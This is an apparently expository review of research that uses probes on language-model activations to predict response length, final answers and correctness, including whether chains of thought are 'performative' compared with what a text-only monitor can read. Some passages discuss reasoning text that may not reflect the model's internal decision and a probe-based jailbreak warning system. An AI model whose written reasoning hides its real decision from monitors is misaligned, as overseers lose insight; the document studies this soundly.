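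We would expect the high figure for malicious requests if the probe mainly recognized malicious text. A classifier that reads only the request might also predict most refusals. According to the revised abstract, a warning system built on the probes reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) by 91%. Judging that result also requires knowing how many harmless requests the system stopped, because refusing every request would reduce jailbreaks by 100%.

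Format errors were harder to predict. The model had to answer in exactly three bullet points or in JSON, a structured data format, with certain fields. In the JSON test, where agreement dropped to 84%, the probes were confident in over 8% of cases on two datasets and never on the third. When Ashok and May tried to predict whether the model would be unsure of its answer, the probes were confident in only about 4% of cases.

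The probes also agreed with the model slightly less often when its output was long. The correlation between output length and agreement was −0.06, compared with −0.004 for input length. Ashok and May conclude that longer outputs are harder to predict. That is plausible, but this correlation accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, and most of the explanations were short. Reasoning models are a harder test because they can write thousands of tokens before they answer. Other studies have trained probes to predict these models' answers, their tool calls and whether their reasoning will succeed.

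Larger models were easier to predict in a comparison of Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Early layers consistently did poorly, but whether middle or late layers did best varied by dataset, for both the probes' accuracy and their confidence. Ashok and May used layer 18 for all their main results, so another layer would probably give higher agreement on some datasets.

### Six properties of a response

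Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, predicted a wider range of properties. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the base version of each. All responses were generated with greedy decoding. Their probes were MLPs with one hidden layer, and they chose the layer to probe and the number of hidden units by search.

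| Property of the response | Layers where the probes did best |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Middle, with a partial decline in the last layers |
| Number of reasoning steps in a math solution | Middle, with a partial decline in the last layers |
| Which of four animals appears in a story | Late |
| Which of five options the model chooses after explaining | Late |
| Whether the chosen answer is correct | About equal after the first few layers |
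| Whether the model judges a statement correctly | About equal after the first few layers |

The probes did better than chance on all six properties, and in the chat models their predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values. When Dong and colleagues tested the probes on a different dataset for the same task, they were less accurate but still above chance. The probes needed few hidden units, with accuracy no longer improving beyond about 8 for the last two properties in the table, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for the animal and the chosen option. Within each model family, larger models' responses were easier to predict.

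These results depend less on the prompt alone than the paper's summary suggests. To get more data, Dong and colleagues cut responses off at random points, several tokens before the animal or the chosen option appeared, and added the hidden states from those points to the dataset. They kept all the pieces of each response in the same split, which prevents leaks from training to testing but means the test data also included partial responses. In one of their examples, the model writes that the answer is the grocery cart and then gives the letter B. A state taken a few tokens before the letter makes the prediction easy, because the explanation has already named the option.

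This may also be why the animal and the chosen option were most readable in late layers. The last layers specialize in the next token, and in many of the added examples the animal or option was only a few tokens away. For the same reason, it would be unfair to compare these layers with Ashok and May's, which come from the prompt alone.

In one experiment, Dong and colleagues applied the trained probes at regular intervals through the response to predict the animal in a story or whether an answer was correct. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. The high early accuracy shows that activations near the beginning held some information about the response. The researchers interpret the dip as a phase in which the model's computation is mainly about the next few words. The dip could also come from the training data, if it included many states from the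 prompt and from just before the key word, and fewer from in between.

Dong and colleagues succeeded in predicting correctness where Ashok and May failed, although the two studies share two sources of questions. The half-written responses and nonlinear probes may have helped Dong and colleagues. Ashok and May's questions had only two options, so lucky guesses would also have made their labels noisier.

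### How long the response will be

Response length is convenient to study because the labels are exact and take no extra work to collect. Predicting it can also help servers schedule their work. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict response length in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each probe took the states of all layers as input, so the probe for Llama 3.1 8B had about 135,000 weights. They compared the probe's prediction at the last token of the prompt with always guessing the dataset's median length. The table shows the average error for Llama in tokens.

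| Dataset | Constant guess | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Counting up to a given number | 150.2 | 29.7 |
| Counting down from a given number | 150.2 | 5.3 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| MATH (competition math) | 166.3 | 115.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exams) | 204.2 | 117.2 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 212.2 | 141.7 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.9 | 44.2 |

The probe had the lower error on every dataset and model tested. The results leave out responses that hit a limit of 1,024 tokens, so they don't show whether a probe can recognize a very long response in advance. For Llama, this excluded less than 1% of the responses on GSM8K but more than 30% on OpenThoughts.

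Merzouk and colleagues also measured how much random sampling limits the prediction of response length on GSM8K. They drew ten responses per prompt and found that a guess based on nine of them missed the tenth's length by 34.8 tokens on average. The probe's error was 42.3 tokens, which is 69% of the way from the constant guess's error to this limit.

They then predicted the response's length from the text alone, using a linear model based on the prompt's length and words. Its error was 50.5 tokens, so these simple features gave about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. A better text-only predictor might get closer to the probe, so the other half is an upper limit on what the activations add.

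In another control, they trained probes on shuffled lengths and tested them on the true ones. These probes did much worse, but so would any probe trained on the wrong labels, however capable it was of computing the length itself, so the comparison with the text-only predictor is more useful.

During the response, one can estimate the remaining length by subtracting one from the first estimate for each token generated, or by probing the hidden state again at every position. With Llama on GSM8K, counting down gave an average error of 44.0 tokens, and probing every position gave 36.6. Probing again was better by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset and worse in five, so the hidden states usually contain information about the remaining length that was not readable at the end of the prompt.

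The estimate can also go up. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often precedes a correction. It fell by an average of 0.7 tokens at comparable positions without that word. Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come long before the end, so the jump doesn't necessarily mean that the model had revised an estimate of its own.

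### Where length becomes readable

To find out which layers matter, Merzouk and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B, again with school math problems. The error was high at the early layers, fell through the middle third of the network, and leveled off in the upper third at around 80 tokens. The probe on all layers had a lower error than any single-layer probe. With enough data, it should do at least as well as any of them, because it can copy one by setting its other weights to zero. Its lower error suggests that different layers make different parts of the information readable.

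These probes read states throughout the response, not just at the prompt, so the curve doesn't show where the length becomes readable before the first word.

An earlier scheduling study by Shahout and colleagues (2024) found layers 8 to 15 the most informative. The two studies differ in model and method, and Merzouk and colleagues conclude that the best layers depend on the setup. The most important difference may be that Shahout and colleagues used a nonlinear network. Dong and colleagues did too, and they also found that length was most readable in the middle layers. A nonlinear probe can reach its best result at an earlier layer than a linear one, as in the exclusive-or example, but this doesn't explain why its accuracy would decline in later layers. If the last layers dropped information about length, the linear probes should have got worse there too, but they didn't.

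### Whether to call it planning

Dong and colleagues say that a model exhibits response planning if a probe on its prompt states can predict a property of the response better than chance. By this definition, a model plans whenever its prompt contains a clue to the response. If the prompt is an instruction to count from 0 to 250, a probe can predict a long response from the number alone. Merzouk and colleagues' probes trained on counting tasks seem to have done this, since they did no better than the constant guess in any of 22 attempts on ordinary questions and problems. Probes trained on ordinary text beat the constant guess on the counting tasks in 10 of 18 attempts, so they had probably learned something more general about length.

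Dong and colleagues argue more specifically that the properties become readable gradually over the layers, and not from the initial embeddings. They take this as evidence of learned computation and against a simple statistical correlation. But any property of the prompt, including its topic, has to reach the last token through attention, so a probe for the topic would also become more accurate over the layers.

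Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and the chat models' estimates were only slightly better, while the probes did well. They take this to mean that models plan more than they can report. However, the probes were trained on many examples of true lengths, whereas the chat models were given none and the base models only a few in the prompt, so part of the probes' advantage comes from training.

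A plan, in the ordinary sense, guides what one does later. A model would therefore have a plan only if its later computation used the predicted property. Dong and colleagues leave open whether it does, and Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate.

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the direction their probe found can influence response length. While Llama solved school math problems, they added a vector along this direction to the hidden states at layer 24 of 32. Depending on the vector's sign and size, the average response ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without it. At layers 8 and 16, the effects were erratic, and in some settings most responses reached the length limit. They didn't try random vectors of the same size, so part of the effect may come from adding any vector that large. The vector could also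 change how likely the response is to end at each step, without the model ever using an estimate of the total length. The probes in all of these studies make predictions, but showing that the model plans would require evidence that it uses the information they read.

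## Following the answer through a chain of thought

A probe on the prompt makes one prediction before the model writes anything. Applying a probe at every point of the reasoning also shows when the answer becomes readable and whether it changes. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which both write a long chain of thought before they answer.

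The four-option questions came from two sets. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, most of which require recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps of reasoning. Boppana and colleagues split each chain of thought into paragraphs, which they call steps, and tried to predict the model's final answer from the text or activations up to a given step.

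### Three predictors

Their predictors include a probe on the model's activations and forced answering, which cuts the reasoning off early and has the model answer from what is left. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) had used forced answering after each sentence of reasoning to test whether models depend on their explanations. Boppana and colleagues cut off the reasoning, add the marker that ends it and the start of an answer, and compare the model's logits for the four answer letters.

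The last predictor is a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which acts as a monitor and sees only text. It reads the question and the reasoning so far, then names the letter that the first model seems to be heading for. It is told to reply "N/A" if the text gives no clear sign, and not to solve the question itself.

Boppana and colleagues call a chain of thought performative if the probe and forced answering can predict the answer well before the monitor can. This comparison shows whether the text has revealed the answer, but not whether predicting the answer requires activations. R1 answers most MMLU questions correctly, so a reader who was allowed to solve them could often predict R1's answer from the question alone.

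### A probe that reads every token so far

A linear probe reads the hidden state of a single token, and in the middle of a long chain of thought that token may be a comma. An attention probe reads all the tokens up to that point and learns which of them to use. In the simplest form of the design that EleutherAI describes, it computes a weight for each position *i* and then a weighted sum:

*a*(*i*) = exp(*q* · *x*(*i*)) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *x*(*j*))

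prediction = softmax( Σᵢ *a*(*i*) *W* *x*(*i*) )

The learned vector *q* gives each hidden state a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The matrix *W* turns each state into four numbers, one per option. If one token's state in a 500-token chain of thought scores 8 and the others score 0, that token gets 86% of the weight, compared with 0.2% in a plain average. The probe is only slightly larger than a linear one. R1's hidden states have 7,168 numbers each, so *W* has 28,672 and *q* adds 7,168.

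Boppana and colleagues trained one such probe per layer on MMLU questions. They cut the training examples off at random points so that the probes would work at any position. On held-out questions, the best probe for R1 matched the model's final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe matched it 31.9% of the time, and an attention probe trained on random labels 28.2%, which is about chance. Boppana and colleagues conclude that R1 doesn't keep its answer in the state of every token.

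That is plausible, though the linear probe may have been at a disadvantage because it used the training settings that worked best for the attention probe. These settings matter a great deal, since the attention probe itself scored only 25.5% with a learning rate a hundred times lower. The result also doesn't conflict with Ashok and May's success with linear probes, because each of their probes had to work at only one position, the end of the prompt.

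### Single tokens in a smaller study

A study one researcher posted on an online forum also found little with single-token probes. It used Google's Gemma 3 27B and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, keeping only the right option and one wrong one for each. The researcher trained linear probes on every fourth layer at each of the last 100 tokens of the chain of thought, which averaged 260 tokens. The labels were the correct answers, which usually matched Gemma's own because it got 86% of the questions right.

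The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until about 40 tokens before the end, rose slowly, and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last 10 tokens. It was highest in the middle layers. When another prompt told the model to pick an answer first and then state how likely it was to be right, the probes predicted the answer earlier, presumably because the model had already written it. Two nonlinear methods did worse than the linear probes. The probes were less reliable in the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, which was tested on 250 questions.

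The researcher concluded that a model uses the chain of thought as a scratchpad and computes its answer late, by attending to everything it has written. Given the results for R1, it is also possible that a few scattered tokens hold the answer and that a probe on any one position usually misses them. The forum study isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it had 500 independent examples for vectors of about 5,000 numbers and gave its models harder questions. An earlier post, *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, also described preliminary experiments with older models that failed to detect changes of belief.

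A single token's state depends heavily on what comes next. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the probes' accuracy dropped at the last positions, where the model always writes the same closing symbols, which don't depend on the answer. The model's probabilities for A and B at the last position still indicated the answer.

### Which layers

According to Boppana and colleagues, attention probes can read the final answer in the second half of R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's. The captions in their appendix give slightly different ranges. In R1, the answer becomes readable quite suddenly at layer 20 of 61, about a third of the way through the network. In GPT-OSS, it is readable in the last two thirds of the layers, with some success in the first few. On MMLU, the best probes were near the middle of both networks, at layer 32 in R1 and layer 17 of 36 in GPT-OSS.

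The layer at which a probe can read the answer is harder to interpret during a chain of thought than at the end of a prompt. Once R1 has written "so B is correct", that sentence is part of its input, so a probe can read the letter from even an early layer, although the model may have needed all 61 layers to write the sentence. The clearest evidence about depth therefore comes from the start of the reasoning, before any such text exists. A probe could already predict R1's answer there well above chance.

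A probe can also miss an answer that a layer contains because the probe failed to train. In a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained on R1's outputs), probes on most layers could not read the answer, while those on a few layers read it early in the chain of thought. Boppana and colleagues suspect that unstable training caused this gap, rather than a real difference between layers.

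### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final letter with high accuracy from the first step, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On GPQA, all three started low and improved gradually. To quantify this, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each predictor's accuracy and computed the average difference in slope between the curves.

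| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the length of the whole chain of thought is set to 1, a value of 0.417 means that the monitor's accuracy rose about 42 percentage points more than the probe's. The measure compares how much the predictors improve, not how accurate they are, so it would be 0 if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor from start to finish. Boppana and colleagues report that the probe and forced answering do stay ahead on GPQA. R1's value of 0.012 therefore means that the text and the activations become more informative at about the same rate, not that the text reveals everything.

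The probes used on GPQA were trained only on MMLU questions, and they were less accurate on GPQA, averaging 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. A poor probe could make the answer seem to emerge late. But forced answering requires no training and gives almost the same slopes, so poor probes can't be the main reason the answer appears late. Both models also sampled their reasoning, which may limit how accurate any predictor can be at the start of a hard question. This would fit the view that the answer is still undecided at that point.

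Results for smaller models resembled those for harder questions. Averaged over all positions on MMLU, probe accuracy was 55% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. In the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and climbed steeply in the second half of the reasoning. The gap between probe and monitor was also narrower in the smaller models, especially early on. The likely reason is that a large model can recall answers that a small one has to work out. The figures for the distilled models are less certain because the probes were unstable, and these models differ from R1 in training as well as size.

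In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model interrupted in the middle of a calculation may give whatever answer fits the calculation so far.

### The final answer or the next one mentioned

When a model compares options, it writes their names, and its hidden state just before it writes "C" must encode "C". A probe for the final answer might detect this upcoming word instead. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes for the upcoming word and the final answer at the same positions. They used an artificial reasoning task with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, if it hadn't yet named the right one.

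In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe predicted the upcoming candidate answer correctly 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against a chance level of 18.6%. Accuracy on the final answer was still at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but reached 86% one token before. High probe accuracy just before the conclusion may therefore be weak evidence of when the model settled on its answer.

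The same team then tested a setup closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, using an attention probe on Qwen3-8B with MMLU questions. At positions where the next letter the model mentioned was not its final answer, the layer 22 probe for the final answer beat a constant guess by 63 points, and the probe for the next letter beat it by 23. Before the model had mentioned any letter, the final-answer probe already beat a constant guess by 40 points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. This is good evidence that such a probe can track what the model will say and not just what is true.

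Han and colleagues changed the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe at once, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. The task seems a likely cause. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the artificial problems after reasoning, yet probes at the end of the prompt predicted the answer no better than chance, so the activations may not have contained the answer until the model had reasoned through the problem.

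They also tried to repeat the early readings with a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model, using a probe on only the last 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the chain of thought, the probe matched the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. By the end, it reached 91.5%. Boppana and colleagues' probes on a model of the same type used all the text so far and averaged 64%. The short window probably explains part of the gap, since it excludes any earlier token that holds the answer.

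### Changes of mind

Chains of thought often contain phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". If these appeared just as often when the answer was never in doubt, they would be for show. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark every step with backtracking, a sudden insight or reconsideration. They then singled out the MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These made up 215 of R1's 522 traces.

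R1 changed course 0.020 times per step in the high-confidence traces and 0.045 times in the others. Over 50 steps, that is about one change compared with a little over two. GPT-OSS had higher rates in both groups, at 0.053 and 0.096. The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Given R1's overall rate of 0.038, roughly one in seven of its changes of course came from a high-confidence trace. Harder questions may also lead to both lower confidence and more reconsideration, even if the two are unrelated at a particular step.

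Boppana and colleagues tested more closely whether reconsiderations in the text happen around the same time as shifts in the probe's answer. They looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's top answer, then checked the next ten steps for reconsiderations. In R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, which suggests that the activations change first and the words follow. This pattern disappeared on GPQA, and reconsiderations had little or no effect on later shifts on either dataset.

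For GPT-OSS, the main text reports the opposite order, with reconsiderations before shifts. In the appendix, however, a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts on MMLU but occurred in only 35% of the stretches without a shift, so shifts also came before reconsiderations. On GPQA, reconsiderations were less common after a shift. The results also varied considerably with the size of the window and of the shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent order.

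In one of the two example traces, the probe's prediction changes at about the same point as R1's written reasoning. The question is what Python 3 outputs for the command "print tuple[0]", given a tuple whose first element is 'abcd'. This command prints the first element in Python 2 but is an error in Python 3, where "print" needs parentheses. At the start of R1's reasoning, the probe predicts option B, which follows the Python 2 rule. The probe's confidence in B rises to 90% as R1 goes through the options one by one. At step 38, R1 gets to the version number, identifies the difference, and corrects its answer.

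### Stopping early

If a probe is well calibrated, a system can use its confidence to decide when to stop the reasoning and return the probe's answer. Such a system can stop at any step, whereas Ashok and May's decides at the end of the prompt. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) had earlier tested early stopping with a probe that predicts whether an intermediate answer is correct.

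Boppana and colleagues report that stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU saves 68% of the tokens and keeps 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saves 50% of the tokens and also keeps 97% of the accuracy. If R1 normally got 90% of the questions right, it would get about 87% right with early stopping.

The abstract instead reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at "similar accuracy", without giving the thresholds. A lower threshold on MMLU and a higher one on GPQA could produce these figures, since the saving depends on where one stops. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, gives a figure of up to 68%. The figures of 68% and 50% are more useful because they come with both a threshold and an accuracy.

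In the Python example, a system that stopped at 90% would have returned the answer that R1 later rejected. The large saving on MMLU also needs to be compared with forcing an answer at the first step, which already does well on these questions and would skip nearly all of the reasoning.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, compared using a probe to stop a model's reasoning early with cutting the reasoning at a fixed percentage of its length. Their probe classifies each sentence by whether the model, if forced to answer there, would have no clear answer, a temporary one or its final one. On competition math with GPT-OSS 20B, cutting at a fixed percentage lowered accuracy from 80% to as little as 57%. Stopping at the first sentence that the probe classified as final kept 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five such sentences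 in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. The probe evidently adapts to the individual trace, although losing 11% of the accuracy is not negligible.

### Idle text or a check

If B can be read from the activations halfway through the chain of thought and the model ends with B, the second half may have done nothing, or the model may have used it to check the answer and found no mistake. The curve would look the same in both cases, because a check changes the answer only when it finds a mistake.

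Some of the best evidence for idle text comes from Scalena and colleagues. They made three open models from different families answer after every sentence of their reasoning on math, logic and science problems. With GPT-OSS 20B on competition math, confidence typically rose in one jump, 4.6 times as large as the next largest. They call the sentence where this jump occurs the commitment boundary. It came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and after 43 to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B. After the boundary, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with all of it.

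Unlike Boppana and colleagues, they found that the model family mattered more than the difficulty of the problem. However, they left out every trace in which the model was right without reasoning, and those traces came from the easy questions on which R1's reasoning looked most performative.

They also changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on harder math problems, then forced the model to answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases. When they changed 20% of the numbers before it and removed the later text, the answer stayed the same in 61%. Changing half of the numbers lowered these rates to 72% and 27%. So the text before the boundary matters much more, but the later text also affects the answer, since changing half of its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

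Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, reach a similar view with the logit lens. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, they checked at each step whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether the text had already stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the lens's probability hardly changed while the model kept writing. The answer is stable during these steps almost by definition, so it is more informative that accuracy didn't change when Li and colleagues replaced the text of such steps.

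Other results suggest that a readable answer can still change. In many of the traces that Scalena and colleagues studied, the model would have given a different answer earlier on, with an average confidence of 0.69. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. In hindsight, the earlier answers fall before the boundary, but someone watching the model write couldn't be sure that a confident answer would last. Boppana and colleagues also chose their high-confidence traces in hindsight, by requiring that confidence never drop. Estimating how often confident answers change would require taking every trace that reaches 90% confidence and counting those that end with a different answer.

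*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also finds early signals of the final answer, mainly on questions about meaning that need little step-by-step reasoning. Predictions from these signals were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, and precise answers became readable only near the end. These early signals seem more like an initial guess than a finished decision. For R1 on MMLU, where early readings are highly accurate, an initial guess may often be enough to answer the question.

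The tests so far can't show whether the later text would correct an error. When Scalena and colleagues altered numbers before the boundary, they forced an answer at once, so the model wrote no later text that could have corrected the change. A more direct test would alter the same numbers and let the model continue. If it often recovered the original answer, the later text would be correcting errors, even though it changes almost nothing in an unaltered trace. Scalena and colleagues caution that this text may also have uses that a forced answer doesn't measure, such as helping with follow-up questions. Another option is to alter the activations instead of the text, as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does for answers that are readable before the reasoning begins.

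## Control experiments: does the probe read the model or solve the task itself?

A probe that matches a model's answers may be reading the model's choice from the activations, or it may be using the activations to work out the correct answer itself. Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 two-option questions right. A probe that always finds the correct answer agrees with the model 85% of the time, even though it doesn't read the model's choice. It disagrees with the model on all 150 questions the model gets wrong, whereas a probe that reads the model's choice agrees on those too.

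Most real probes will fall somewhere between reading the model and solving the task themselves, and overall agreement can't show where. If a model answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, a probe that matches all 850 correct answers and 50 of the 150 errors has 90% agreement. A probe that matches 765 of the correct answers and 135 of the errors also has 90%. On the errors alone, agreement is 33% for the first probe and 90% for the second.

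### Scoring only the errors

The simplest control is to report agreement separately for the questions the model got wrong. High agreement on these questions rules out a probe that has learned only the correct answers. This control needs no new training, but it leaves few examples. A test set of 300 questions would contain about 45 errors, too few to measure agreement with a standard error reliably below 7 percentage points. Sun and colleagues avoided this by choosing addition problems that the model got wrong half the time.

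A probe can find the correct answer in a model's activations even when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe trained to pick the correct answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, it was right on 73.9% of the trials where the model had output a wrong candidate, compared with 2% for guessing. The paper concludes that the model had the information but didn't use it. As a prediction of the model's output, the probe's answer would be wrong on at least 73.9% of those trials.

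Matching the model on its errors is better evidence, but it still doesn't prove that the probe reads a decision. A classifier given only the question text could also match many errors by learning that the model usually gives the popular answer to questions that involve a common misconception.

### Random labels

A different control measures how much a probe can learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Since the labels are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define

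selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The accuracies on the real task are almost identical, so they don't show that the large MLP can memorize an arbitrary dictionary. Reducing it to 10 hidden units made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

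Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one random label, so the best solution is to memorize each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether a high control score counts against a probe. Its method reached 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

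The method also doesn't carry over easily to predicting a model's answers. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words occur in the training and test data, but questions usually don't recur. If every question gets a random label, even a huge probe that memorizes the training set will score at chance on new questions. The random-label probe that Boppana and colleagues trained did score at chance. This result rules out some mistakes, such as test questions leaking into the training set, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a probe solves the task itself. A closer counterpart to the original control would assign random labels to something that recurs, such as the subject of the question.

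A probe can have high selectivity without reading the model's decision. If the longest option is usually correct, for example, a linear probe may learn this rule easily and still be bad at memorizing random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which seems too generous here.

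### An untrained copy

To rule out the possibility that the architecture alone makes the label readable, one can also train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. This copy computes nothing useful about the question, but it still turns the prompt into thousands of numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that these numbers almost surely identify the prompt. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that random embeddings can outperform trained ones when the probe has many training examples.

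If a probe works better on the trained model than on its untrained copy, training has made the label easier to read. But training also teaches a model to represent a question's topic and how hard it looks, and a probe can use either to predict the answer or whether it is correct. Comparing the model with another trained model that reads the same text is therefore a more demanding test.

### Text-only baselines

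A text-only baseline tests whether the wording, topic and visible difficulty of a question are enough to predict the model's behavior. This matters especially for probes that predict whether the model will be correct, because they can score well just by detecting hard questions.

Afzal and colleagues made such a comparison for chains of thought. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B solve math problems at temperature zero, and balanced the data so that half of the responses were correct. Their probe was an MLP with three hidden layers, trained on the state at the last token of the prompt. The baseline was the same kind of classifier, trained on BERT's encoding of the question. The table shows how often each correctly predicted success or failure before the model had written anything.

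| Model and problems | BERT | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 6.5 |
| Llama, olympiad problems | 69.1% | 76.4% | 7.3 |
| Llama, Chinese school exercises | 66.2% | 69.1% | 2.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 4.6 |
| Mistral, olympiad problems | 68.8% | 71.8% | 3.0 |
| Mistral, Chinese school exercises | 65.5% | 67.1% | 1.6 |

The hidden states did better in all six cases, but in five of them BERT alone achieved most of the improvement over the 50% expected from guessing. With about 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest differences may be noise.

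Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, compare the question with the activations both before and after the model answers. HARISSA is a system for running small models locally. It uses probes to decide whether a model should reason before answering and whether a person should handle the question instead. The text-only baseline is ModernBERT, a newer encoder. These are the AUROCs for predicting correctness with Qwen 3.5 4B, before the fine-tuning that HARISSA adds:

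| Questions | Reasoning first? | Question text | State before answering | State after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | No | 0.540 | 0.594 | 0.716 |
| MedQA | Yes | 0.539 | 0.572 | 0.812 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | No | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.680 |
| MedMCQA | Yes | 0.574 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | No | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| BBH | Yes | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.852 |

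Adding the model's internal state before answering raises the score ModernBERT gets from the question alone by only 0.02 to 0.07. Alkiek and colleagues explain the high text-only scores on BBH by saying that the difficulty of a BBH question is visible in its text, whereas difficulty on the medical sets depends on which facts the model knows. BBH also pools 16 kinds of task, so a classifier may only need to recognize the kind of task. For example, after reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B solves 89% of the BBH questions about the order of events but 42% of the deduction puzzles with seven objects.

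The larger gains come after the answer, with the largest on MedQA with reasoning, where the AUROC rises from 0.572 to 0.812. By then, the response contains text that ModernBERT never received. A classifier that also read the response might gain much of the same advantage. Villuri and colleagues report that when a model writes its own answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible answer matches or beats probes on the hidden states.

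Simple baselines do well elsewhere too. In one evaluation in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule based on length beat two kinds of probe in all 20 runs. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 points better than the best prompt-based baseline, a difference within the noise. The paper gives a good explanation, which is that an answer's correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it. By contrast, the model itself determines whether it refuses or makes up an answer, so its late activations must encode that.

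*Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to classify which capabilities a request calls for, and 220 of its test requests contain misleading words. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text baselines, one of which used sentence embeddings. This is good evidence that the probes use more than surface wording, but the label describes the request, not what the model will do.

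### Is BERT a strong enough reader?

Afzal and colleagues' results suggest that BERT was a weak baseline. When given Llama's complete solutions to the algebra problems, BERT predicted whether they were correct with only 50.6% accuracy, slightly worse than when it was given none of the solution. A model that could follow the algebra would do far better. Afzal and colleagues also appear to have used BERT's vectors without fine-tuning it on the task. They nevertheless call BERT a strong text classifier, and conclude that the hidden states contain information about intermediate calculations that it can't capture.

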